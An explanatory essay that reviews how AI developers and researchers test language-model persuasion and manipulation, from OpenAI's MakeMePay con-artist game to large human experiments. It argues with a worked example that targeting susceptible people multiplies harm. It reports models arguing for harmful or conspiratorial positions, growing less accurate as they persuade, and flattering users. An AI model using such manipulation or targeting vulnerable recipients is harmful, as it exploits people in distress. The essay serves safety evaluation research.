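# Why manipulation evaluations that score message quality can miss deployment risk

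## How persuasion and manipulation by language models are tested

AI companies, academic groups and safety organizations test how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can change what people think and do. They run these tests because the same skill that helps a model persuade someone to quit smoking could also help a fraudster or a propagandist. Most of the tests are scored on the text a model writes or on that text's average effect on volunteers.

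For example, two people might receive the same message, which offers well-paid work from home and asks for a small registration fee by the end of the day. One has a steady job, while the other lost a job last week and has rent due on Friday. Anyone who grades only the wording will give both copies the same grade, but the second person may be much more likely to pay and will miss the money more.

A message's average success rate can hide differences in how it affects people in different circumstances. Suppose, hypothetically, that a message persuades 1% of people in ordinary circumstances and 10% of people who have just lost a job. If 2% of a researcher's volunteers have just lost a job, the researcher will measure a success rate of about 1.2%. A sender who writes only to the newly unemployed will see 10%. Real gaps may be far smaller, and some messages may have none. This raises the question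 of whether tests of language models should measure who receives a message, when, and in what state, or whether scoring the message is enough. Some researchers would first examine how many people a model reaches and how much those people trust it.

### The terms

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by deceit or pressure. Much current testing uses the distinction in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind. The paper defines rational persuasion as relying on relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation as exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to degrade the person's decision-making.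 It acknowledges that the two are hard to separate in practice, and gives the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same conversation.

Part of what troubles us about the message to the unemployed reader is what El-Sayed and colleagues call exploitation, which means taking unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. Their taxonomy separates exploitation from manipulation, and their paper leaves it out of scope. On that division, a truthful offer of an expensive loan, sent only to people who need money too badly to refuse it, might be exploitative without containing a manipulative sentence. Their appendix does list the audience's mental state and the timing of a message among the conditions that affect whether persuasion succeeds, but they wrote in 2024 that how far an AI system can make use of timing had yet to be studied.

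Tests often measure efficacy and propensity. Efficacy is how much a model changes people's beliefs or actions when it tries. Propensity is how often it uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats efficacy as a stand-in for harmful outcomes and propensity as a stand-in for harm in the process itself. Harm in the process can occur even when manipulation fails, because a model that lies to people wrongs them even if they see through it.

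"Targeting" covers both selection, which is choosing whom to approach, and tailoring, which is fitting the message to what is known about the recipient. Either can happen without the other. For example, a lender might mail the same letter to every household in arrears, and a chatbot might reword its case for whoever happens to be typing. Timing is when a message or request arrives, relative to the recipient's circumstances or to earlier contact. Recipient state is a temporary condition, such as fear, excitement, loneliness, fatigue or money trouble, rather than a lasting trait such as personality. In the job example, the text and its tailoring stay constant while the recipient, the moment and the state change together, which is partly why experimenters find them hard to separate.

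Deployment risk is the harm to expect from a model in real use, given who encounters it, how often and in what circumstances. These conditions depend partly on the operator, the business that deploys the model and writes its hidden instructions. The operator may choose the audience and the timing, while the model writes only the messages.

Few tests grade only the text. Many show it to real people and record whether their opinions change. A message-scored evaluation rates a model's text, or measures its average effect on recipients chosen without regard to their situation. In a contextual evaluation, the testers deliberately vary who receives the message, when, or in what state, and measure how the result changes. Even an experiment on thousands of people is message-scored if nobody varied or compared the participants' situations, because a reader can learn very little from the average about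 which people the message persuaded.

### Rated arguments

In April 2024 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Each participant read a claim, such as that governments should regulate emotional AI companions, and rated their support for it from 1 to 7. They then read an argument of about 250 words in favor of the claim and rated their support again. The score was the second rating minus the first, averaged over three readers for each argument and then over all the arguments from one source.

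Anthropic varied the source of the arguments, using five Claude models and human participants competing for a bonus. It also varied the models' prompts. One called for strict logic, for instance, and another allowed the model to invent facts. Anthropic kept the length and format fixed, with one argument and no chance to reply. It also used the same 56 claims throughout, chosen from topics on which few people hold firm views. To check for inattention and noise, it had some participants read arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their opinions barely changed.

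Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from those by human writers, and the prompt that allowed invented facts produced the most persuasive arguments. Most readers' views either did not change or moved by one point. The test suited Anthropic's question, which was whether newer models write more persuasively than older ones. But it used three readers per argument and did not compare readers in different circumstances, so it cannot show whether an argument that moved people by half a point on average would have a larger effect on someone frightened or short of money. Anthropic also acknowledged that reading an isolated argument in an experiment may not resemble how people change their minds elsewhere.

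OpenAI's ChangeMyView test compares the persuasiveness of replies written by models and by people. It uses posts from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes it. OpenAI collected existing posts and persuasive human replies to them, then prompted its models to write their own replies. Human evaluators graded replies from 1 to 5, producing 3,000 gradings. The final score is the probability that a randomly chosen model reply is graded higher than a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI published its results for o3-mini in January 2025. That model and two other OpenAI models scored roughly 80 to 90 percent.

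On the ChangeMyView forum, the person who wrote the original post decides whether a reply changed their mind, but OpenAI's test had an outsider judge how persuasive the reply looked instead. This makes the test closer to rating prose alone than Anthropic's, in which readers reported their own opinions. A companion test came even closer to rating prose alone, because evaluators saw two short political messages side by side, as if on social media, and picked the more persuasive one. OpenAI's o1 won 53.3 percent of its comparisons with GPT-4o. The models in these tests are long out of date, but later researchers have kept using both the designs and the data.

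### Conversations with a before and an after

More recent experiments with people use a dialogue instead of a single argument. In an experiment that Akbulut and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind, participants rated a belief on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, and rated the belief again. The researchers then offered them a chance to act on it, including by committing money. The researchers varied the model's hidden instructions, and a comparison group read fixed information cards with a similar slant.

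The comparison group is the main improvement over the older tests. People may shift their opinions because they have spent ten minutes on a subject, or because they have read one-sided material from any source, and the cards let the researchers subtract that effect. With enough participants, random assignment spreads anxious and unemployed people evenly across the groups, so a difference between groups must come from what they saw. But this balancing also means the headline result doesn't show how a recipient's situation affects their response. To learn whether anxious people respond differently, researchers have to record who is anxious and compare them with the rest, or induce mild anxiety in some participants.

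### Games against a simulated persuadee

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and no ethics board would approve one that defrauds its participants. Developers therefore also use a simulated persuadee, a language model that plays the person being persuaded. *Persuade Me If You Can* (Bozdag et al., 2025) has models converse with each other and scores each on how well it persuades and how easily it gives way. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine published automated methods, seven of which need a model in the persuadee's role.

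In OpenAI's game MakeMePay, the model under test plays a con artist and tries to persuade a second model to pay it. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each model it tested, always with GPT-4o as the target, and recorded both the share of conversations that ended in a payment and the share of the available money that changed hands. A version of o3-mini without its safety mitigations obtained payments in 79 percent of conversations but only 9 percent of the money, or roughly $11 a payment. The model therefore looks much more successful when scored by how often it was paid than by how much money it obtained.

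In MakeMeSay, the model under test receives a secret codeword, such as "crate", and has to steer the conversation until GPT-4o says it. The model loses if GPT-4o, on learning about the game afterwards, can guess the word. OpenAI played 32 games per codeword and reported the share of wins, which was 73 percent for one version of o3-mini. Playing the game breaks no usage policy, so a model has little reason to refuse, but getting someone to say a codeword is very different from anything a real manipulator would want.

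OpenAI labels both games "contextual", but neither is a contextual evaluation in the sense defined above, because the recipient never changes. In MakeMePay, OpenAI told the target that it had just been awarded $100 and should use it rationally. This fixes the recipient's situation in advance, and that situation is nearly the opposite of the one facing the reader with rent due on Friday.

A tester could rewrite that script in a minute. Whether the result would mean anything depends on how well a model imitates a person under strain. One reason for caution is that when Anthropic had models of the 2024 generation score persuasiveness in place of its human readers, their scores did not correlate well with the human ones. Anthropic suspected, among other causes, that the models favored their own arguments and agreed too readily with whatever they read. Models have improved enormously since then,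 but skill at other tasks does not by itself show that a model yields to pressure where a person would.

### Counting attempts and patterns

Other tests score whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) introduced one such test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, from the safety research organization FAR.AI. The researchers instruct the model under test to persuade a simulated user of a statement that the user initially doubts. A third model, outside the conversation, reads each message and judges whether it contains an attempt to persuade. The researchers vary the model and the topic, using 600 topics that range from "cake is better than pie" to abducting people for ransom.

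Every model the researchers tested would argue for harmless statements, and many would also argue for harmful ones. Claude 4 Opus, among the more cautious models, tried to persuade in around 30 percent of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. The researchers reported their results to Google, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme positions. Scoring what a model does is useful in practice because a developer can act on the finding directly.

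For the gravest topics, Kowal and colleagues would count every attempt at persuasion, because one that fails in a test might still work on a vulnerable audience the testers never considered. This seems right for recruitment to a terrorist group, where there is no acceptable audience. Counting every attempt helps less with job offers, loans or supplements, because persuasion about those is ordinary business, nearly every model will engage in it, and the harm depends much more on whom the message reaches.

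A model may also try to persuade people without being told to. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, removed the instruction to persuade from the FAR.AI test and ran it on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In its first reply, the model argued for conspiracy theories in 23 percent of cases and for plainly harmful acts in none. The researchers then trained it further on the arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study, leaving out the deceptive ones. The figures rose to 59 percent for conspiracy theories and 4 percent for harmful acts, although the training material covered only benign topics. The result comes from one small model and may not hold for large commercial ones, but it suggests that developers who train a model to persuade honestly should check whether its other behavior has changed.

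DarkBench counts how often patterns from product design appear in a model's replies. Akbulut and colleagues describe it as a single-turn benchmark (the model answers one prompt and the conversation ends) that focuses on patterns such as sneaking (slipping in changes the user did not ask for), sycophancy and tactics for keeping the user engaged. It includes no human or simulated user for the model to persuade. Because it counts patterns in single replies, it is better suited to measuring flattery, which is visible in one message, than dependence that builds up over weeks.

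The table sets the designs side by side.

| Test | What the testers vary | What they score | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rated arguments | Author of the argument; prompt; claim | Change in support on a 1–7 scale, averaged | One argument of about 250 words; no reply |
| ChangeMyView, by OpenAI | Author of the reply | Grade of 1–5 from outside evaluators | The original posts and the rubric |
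| Before-and-after conversations, by Akbulut and colleagues | Hidden instructions; dialogue or information cards | Change in belief on a 0–100 scale; later actions | The order of steps; at least five rounds of chat |
| MakeMePay, by OpenAI | The con-artist model | Share of conversations with a payment; share of money paid | GPT-4o as a "rational" target with $100 |
| MakeMeSay, by OpenAI | The manipulator model; the codeword | Share of games won | GPT-4o, unaware of the game |
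| Attempt to Persuade Eval, by Kowal and colleagues | The model; the topic | Presence of an attempt to persuade | A simulated user who starts out in doubt |
| DarkBench | The model; the prompt | Presence of manipulative design patterns | A single reply, with no persuadee |

In none of these designs does the tester send the same text to people in different circumstances and compare the results.

### Who calls for such tests

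Company policy on manipulation testing has moved in two directions since 2025. The first version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for monitoring dangerous capabilities, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI assessed persuasion using ChangeMyView and the two games. It rated o3-mini a "medium" persuasion risk because the model's arguments were about as persuasive as human ones on the same topics but did not surpass those of top human writers.

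OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025. It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would now track only capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a statement of how its models should behave), a restriction on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion was missing even from the list of areas for further research, and that including it had been a strength of the original that other companies' frameworks lacked.

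In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025), one of those companies, filled the gap by adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", a threshold of ability beyond which a model could contribute to severe harm. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in direct conversation. In March 2026 King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, still called the threshold exploratory, and reported that the company's manipulation tests, including those of Gemini 3 Pro, are now based on before-and-after experiments on people. King also wrote that the company was exploring how to ethically study discussions of deeply held personal beliefs, where users might be easier to influence.

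Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattack ability. Hacking rather than persuasion prompted the revision.

European rules push companies to address manipulation again. The EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, though Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only where the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Companies can also sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code under the Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models promise to assess a list of systemic risks, which Dementaviciute and colleagues note includes harmful manipulation. The commitment leaves the method open, so a provider could use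 any design in the table above or a different one.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Code and California's law on frontier AI. The framework lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three, but it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and considers many of the risks "best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, which don't closely match the case of one chatbot persuading one person in financial trouble.

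One argument for OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release is that it covers real people in real circumstances, such as debt or a bad week, which no laboratory test reproduces. But monitoring starts only after those people have been exposed to the model. It also covers only what passes through the company's own systems. If a user copies a message out of ChatGPT and emails it, OpenAI may have a record of the text but not of who received it.

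## The case for scoring what the model says

The most practical argument for scoring messages is that a developer can read the text its model produces and change it by retraining the model. The developer cannot choose the reader's circumstances, such as whether the message arrives the day after a layoff.

El-Sayed and colleagues make a version of the case for scoring what the model says. In their example, advice to track calories can help one user reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. A developer can't tell from the advice alone whether it will do good, because too many other things affect the result. It is much easier to agree that deceiving people is wrong, whoever they are, and to train a model not to do it. El-Sayed and colleagues expect this to prevent many bad outcomes indirectly, because people make worse choices when someone has interfered with their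 reasoning.

A company also has to make its release decision before the public has used the model. Akbulut and colleagues argue that the main thing to evaluate at that stage is the model's behavior, because testers can already capture it reliably. They add that if manipulative tactics turned out to predict changes of mind, counting the tactics before release could indicate a model's likely impact.

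Scores are also easier to compare when the audience stays the same. If two models argue for the same claims before similar volunteers, and one reliably moves opinions further, the difference comes from the models. If the audiences also differed, a tester couldn't draw that conclusion. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite comparison as a reason to use automated tests, since researchers can run many of them on the same models.

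It is hard to find anyone who thinks testers need to measure only the text. El-Sayed and colleagues offer their approach as a complement to existing policies on outcomes, and they accept that the recipient's condition and the timing also matter. Akbulut and colleagues found evidence against their own shortcut. In their experiments on public policy, a model instructed to use manipulative tactics did so in 30.3 percent of its responses, while a model given the same goal without that instruction did so in 8.8 percent. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or won a commitment to act. Results also varied among policy, finance and health, and participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. Akbulut and colleagues concluded that developers should test for manipulation in the settings where people are likely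 to use the model.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A more moderate version of the position rests on the empirical claim that what a model says accounts for most of the difference between persuasive and unpersuasive conversations. The largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities published in *Science*.

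Across three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 41 percent further than reading a 200-word message it had written. Between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

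Larger models were more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. But the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among models that companies had refined with their own methods. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size were 3.5 points apart. They differed in their post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

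The researchers then tried post-training models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations barely helped. They got better results by training a second model to predict which reply would change the person's mind, and using it to choose among at least a dozen candidates at every turn. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models and about 0.6 points to that of commercial models. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

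Prompting mattered about as much. The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling and moral reframing, or presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values. The most persuasive prompt told the model to focus on facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only asked the model to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing did worse than the basic prompt.

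To find out why, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75 percent among the models that companies had refined themselves.

Personalization added much less. The researchers tried putting the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, training models on conversations labeled with personal details, and using those details to choose among replies. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one point. This result concerns tailoring alone, and Akbulut and colleagues cite a dedicated experiment on psychological profiles that found a clearer benefit.

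The models also became less accurate as they became more persuasive. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found 81 percent accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. Telling a Llama model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of producing so many claims. This loss of accuracy supports scoring the text, because a tester can check a claim without knowing anything about its reader.

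These results show that content matters a great deal, but they are weaker evidence that the recipient matters little. The 44 percent describes variation between conditions that differed in the model, its training and its instructions. The study did not vary participants' circumstances, so they could not explain any of that variation. It did find a large difference between recipients. The average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points overall but by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed, a gap larger than the effect of prompting, of post-training or of a tenfold increase in computation. Part of the gap is arithmetic, since someone who already rates a claim at 90 can rise by only 10. An opinion about housing policy is also very different from a circumstance such as a missed rent payment. Still, a campaign that knew people's opinions could use them to choose whom to approach.

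### Against debaters and fundraisers

If the amount of information drives persuasion, a model should be more persuasive than skilled people who can't type as fast. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions by text without being told whether their partner was a person or a model. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, were all instructed to use facts in their arguments.

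The researchers gave the human side many advantages. Besides ordinary survey participants, they recruited 87 of the top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for a second experiment after about eight hours of coaching, in which they practiced against the model and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Finally, the researchers recruited 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

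The table gives the results in points on the 0–100 scale, compared with a chat on a neutral subject.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the second experiment, the researchers also held the models to human length and speed. The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the unrestricted models averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. With these limits, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they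 had learned fell by about 12 points each, roughly twice as far as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation or felt understood.

Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for it, they found no significant difference between human and AI persuaders. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasive effect less well than the total number. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had made things up. A tester who checks facts can therefore find a problem that recipients would not report.

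The restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A transcript shows how long a reply is but not how quickly it arrived. Hackenburg and colleagues consider it possible that a rapid stream of claims leaves people less time to think of objections. If so, someone who graded only the words would miss part of the effect.

Researchers also disagree about which feature of a text makes it persuasive. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paired people taking a ten-question quiz with a partner who steered them toward a right or wrong answer. Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5 percent of the time and human partners, who had money at stake, 59.9 percent of the time. An analysis of the wording suggested that Claude was more persuasive because it expressed more conviction.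 In the experiments with debaters, the same markers of conviction did not account for the AI's lead. Both results could be right, because a person facing a trivia question may have little to go on except the partner's confidence, while a political argument leaves more room for facts. If so, a tester would need to know the task before choosing which feature to score. Claude's influence also weakened over repeated interactions, which a score for a single message would miss.

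The fourth experiment measured donations. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and asked them to raise money for the same charity. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same task and was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and Claude by about 21 pence. This shows that the AI's advantage can extend from opinions to spending, though giving up part of a small bonus costs participants very little.

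Five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

### Similar effects across audiences

Someone who only wants to compare persuaders may not need to know exactly how much each audience moves, as long as the same persuader comes out ahead with all of them. The debater and canvasser experiments offer some evidence that the ranking holds across audiences. Hackenburg and colleagues used 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics to divide participants into 49 subgroups, and the AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of them. Only two characteristics clearly affected the size of the lead, which was larger among people who initially agreed less with the position and among those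 who knew less about the issue. However, all the participants had chosen to take part in paid online surveys, and the researchers note that people who would avoid such conversations might respond differently.

The best-known evidence for consistent effects predates chatbots. Researchers in many fields have assumed that persuasion depends on how well the sender, message, audience and moment match, so that small average effects conceal large ones in particular circumstances. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested this idea in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020). They repeated nearly the same experiment in 29 weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign. Each time, they randomly assigned 1,000 or 2,000 Americans to watch current campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement, then asked about the candidates. The resulting 59 experiments covered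 49 campaign advertisements and 34,000 participants.

On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, in battleground states and elsewhere, and for advertisements that attacked or promoted a candidate. Effects on voting intentions may have declined slightly as the election approached. Because the design stayed the same throughout, differences in surveys and methods did not confound these comparisons.

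They also explain how researchers could have come to expect larger differences. A few of the 59 experiments produced large or statistically significant results by chance, in different directions. If journals had published only those experiments, theorists might have attributed the results to the content of the ads or the week the ads ran.

"Small" needs qualifying, though, because the effect on voting intentions had a standard deviation of two percentage points across experiments. An advertisement one standard deviation above the average would shift votes by 2.7 points, almost four times the average. Coppock and colleagues could not rule out that the variation was due to chance, and even a nearly fourfold difference is much smaller than the tenfold difference in the hypothetical job message.

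This is good evidence that researchers should not assume large differences between audiences without measuring them. It is less informative about fraud or financial pressure. Coppock and colleagues classified recipients by party and state, measured time by the campaign calendar, and tested advertisements for famous candidates about whom many people had already made up their minds. None of these comparisons resembles the situation of a worried person deciding whether to pay a stranger.

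### Changing minds and getting people to act

Many harms that manipulation tests are meant to anticipate involve actions, such as sending money. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied whether the features that change opinions also change behavior. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered a name and email address on a separate website.

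The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the conditions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Of the eight strategies compared in the second, prompting the model to provide information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The strategy that produced the most signatures, which let the model combine all the others, raised signing by 23.7 points.

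This limits what a tester can learn from counting factual claims, since the density of claims predicted opinion change so well but did not predict action. A developer could reduce that density and lower the model's persuasion scores, yet leave it just as good at getting people to sign a petition. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while extra signatures came mainly from people who did. An average over all volunteers therefore understates what someone could achieve by asking only sympathizers to act.

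Every strategy produced more signatures than the control conversation, so the result isn't a reason to ignore the text. But it does mean that a message-scored test should measure the behavior the developer is worried about, as the donation experiment did, instead of inferring it from opinions.

### Nine tests of the same models

The argument from comparison assumes that different tests would give roughly the same answer about which models are most persuasive. Experiments on people had already given reason to doubt this. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between models and human persuaders, but large differences between studies. The choice of model, the design of the conversation and the subject together accounted for about 82 percent of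 the variation. That figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 12 results, and the models were much older than those that beat the debaters. Even so, two of the three factors, conversation design and subject, were part of the test's setup rather than properties of the model.

In October 2026 Dementaviciute and colleagues provided a much more direct check. They adapted nine published automated tests, including MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, and ran them on the same fifteen models. GPT-4.1 mini played the simulated persuadee and GPT-4o acted as judge wherever a test needed one. They then compared the tests' rankings of the models using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

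One test gave unstable results, so the main analysis uses the other eight. The average rank correlation between those eight was 0.25. The smallest models ranked near the bottom on most of them, but among the five frontier models, which included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the average correlation was 0.00. Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Random error is probably not the main reason for the low agreement, because correcting for it raised the average only from 0.25 to 0.29.

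The main objection to treating a message score as a general measure of persuasiveness is that the choice of test largely determined how frontier models ranked, and those are the models that mostly concern regulators and safety teams. Dementaviciute and colleagues warn that a low score on one task may give a false sense of safety. The EU's Code of Practice lets providers choose the method, so a company could in good faith pick the one test on which its model looks harmless.

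Refusals account for part of the disagreement. The researchers gave a refused attempt a score of zero, the same as an attempt that persuaded nobody. Claude Fable 5.1 refused nearly every game of MakeMePay and every game of MakeMeSay, even though the only goal in MakeMeSay is to get the other player to say a codeword. It was among the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion and among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. Its low scores mostly reflect its unwillingness to take part rather than how well it could manipulate someone if it tried.

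Some models declined less openly. When one test asked for a paragraph supporting a false factual claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64 percent of its paragraphs. When it argued for the claim, it convinced the simulated persuadee 91 percent of the time, compared with a median of 63 percent for the fifteen models. A developer who saw only the overall score could mistake a capable but reluctant model for a weak one. That mistake matters if a user finds a way around the model's safeguards.

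Defenders of message scoring reasonably reply that scores can be consistent if testers separate willingness from ability and compare tasks of the same kind. When the researchers excluded refused and empty attempts, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34, although this removed only open refusals. On the false-claim test, they also excluded paragraphs that corrected the claim, which raised the test's average agreement with the other tests from −0.26 to 0.38. The five tests of rational persuasion agreed with one another at about 0.56 even with refusals included.

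The reply works better for honest argument than for manipulation, because the three manipulation tests had an average correlation of only 0.03 with one another. Even the agreement among the rational-persuasion tests may reflect general ability more than persuasion. The correlation between two of them, one on political opinions and one on eating less meat, fell from 0.56 to −0.01 after the researchers adjusted the rankings for each model's knowledge, reasoning and ability to follow instructions. The division between persuasion and manipulation is also tentative, since it rests on only eight tests and was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of groupings they had tried.

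Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using several tasks that match the risk in question, reporting refusals separately from success, and stating how closely the scores follow general capability. They also note that developers can measure ability more directly by testing a model before its final safety training. Developers can do all of this while scoring only what the model says. The scores would then be more useful for deciding what to fix, but they would still not estimate deployment risk.

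The comparison's test on eating less meat used two simulated recipients, one written to be easy to persuade and the other to be hard. The fifteen models ranked differently with each recipient, and the correlation between the two rankings was −0.30. Fifteen models are too few to show that the order really reversed, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the same models would rank highest with any audience. Both recipients were GPT-4.1 mini following different descriptions, so real people might not differ in the same way.

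## The case for measuring the person and the moment as well

The case for contextual evaluation starts from harm rather than persuasiveness. A fraudulent job offer costs the reader money only if the reader complies, and the same fee hurts some people much more than others. To estimate the harm from a message, we can take each person it reaches, multiply the chance that they comply by what they would lose, and add up the results:

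*H* = Σ *p*(*m*, *xᵢ*, *tᵢ*) × *Lᵢ*

Here *m* is the message, *xᵢ* is a person it reaches, and *tᵢ* is the moment it arrives, including that person's state. The chance of compliance, *p*, depends on all three. *Lᵢ* is the person's loss.

A message-scored evaluation estimates the average of *p*, the chance of compliance, over the people and moments in the test. A tester could multiply that average by the number of people a model will reach and by their average loss, but this gives the right expected total loss only if two conditions hold. First, deployment must draw people and moments the same way the test did, or the chance of compliance must be about the same for everyone. Second, the people most likely to comply must not also be the ones with the most to lose. Someone who writes only to people behind on their rent may violate both conditions.

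### A worked example

Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 are in a susceptible state, perhaps because they have just lost a job. A message wins over 23% of them and 3% of the other 900. That makes 23 people in the first group and 27 in the second, or 5% of the town. A tester with a representative sample of volunteers would report a success rate of 5%.

Now suppose the sender can contact only 100 people. The table shows how many victims to expect.

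| Whom the sender contacts | Susceptible people among the 100 | Expected victims |
|---|---|---|
| People chosen at random | 10 | 5 |
| People chosen at random, with a message one fifth better | 10 | 6 |
| People picked by a selector who is right 30% of the time | 30 | 9 |
| Only susceptible people | 100 | 23 |

The selector in the third row nearly doubles the number of victims, even though it is wrong about 70 of the 100 people. A selector would need to be right only 15% of the time to match the better message, compared with 10% for random selection. With random selection, the message would have to be 80% better to reach nine victims.

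These results depend mostly on the gap between 23% and 3%, which is invented. If the message won over 6% of susceptible people and about 4.9% of everyone else, the average would still be 5%, but a sender with a perfect list would get only six victims, no more than from the better message. Real gaps can be this small: in Coppock and colleagues' study, the effects of campaign advertisements hardly varied with the audience.

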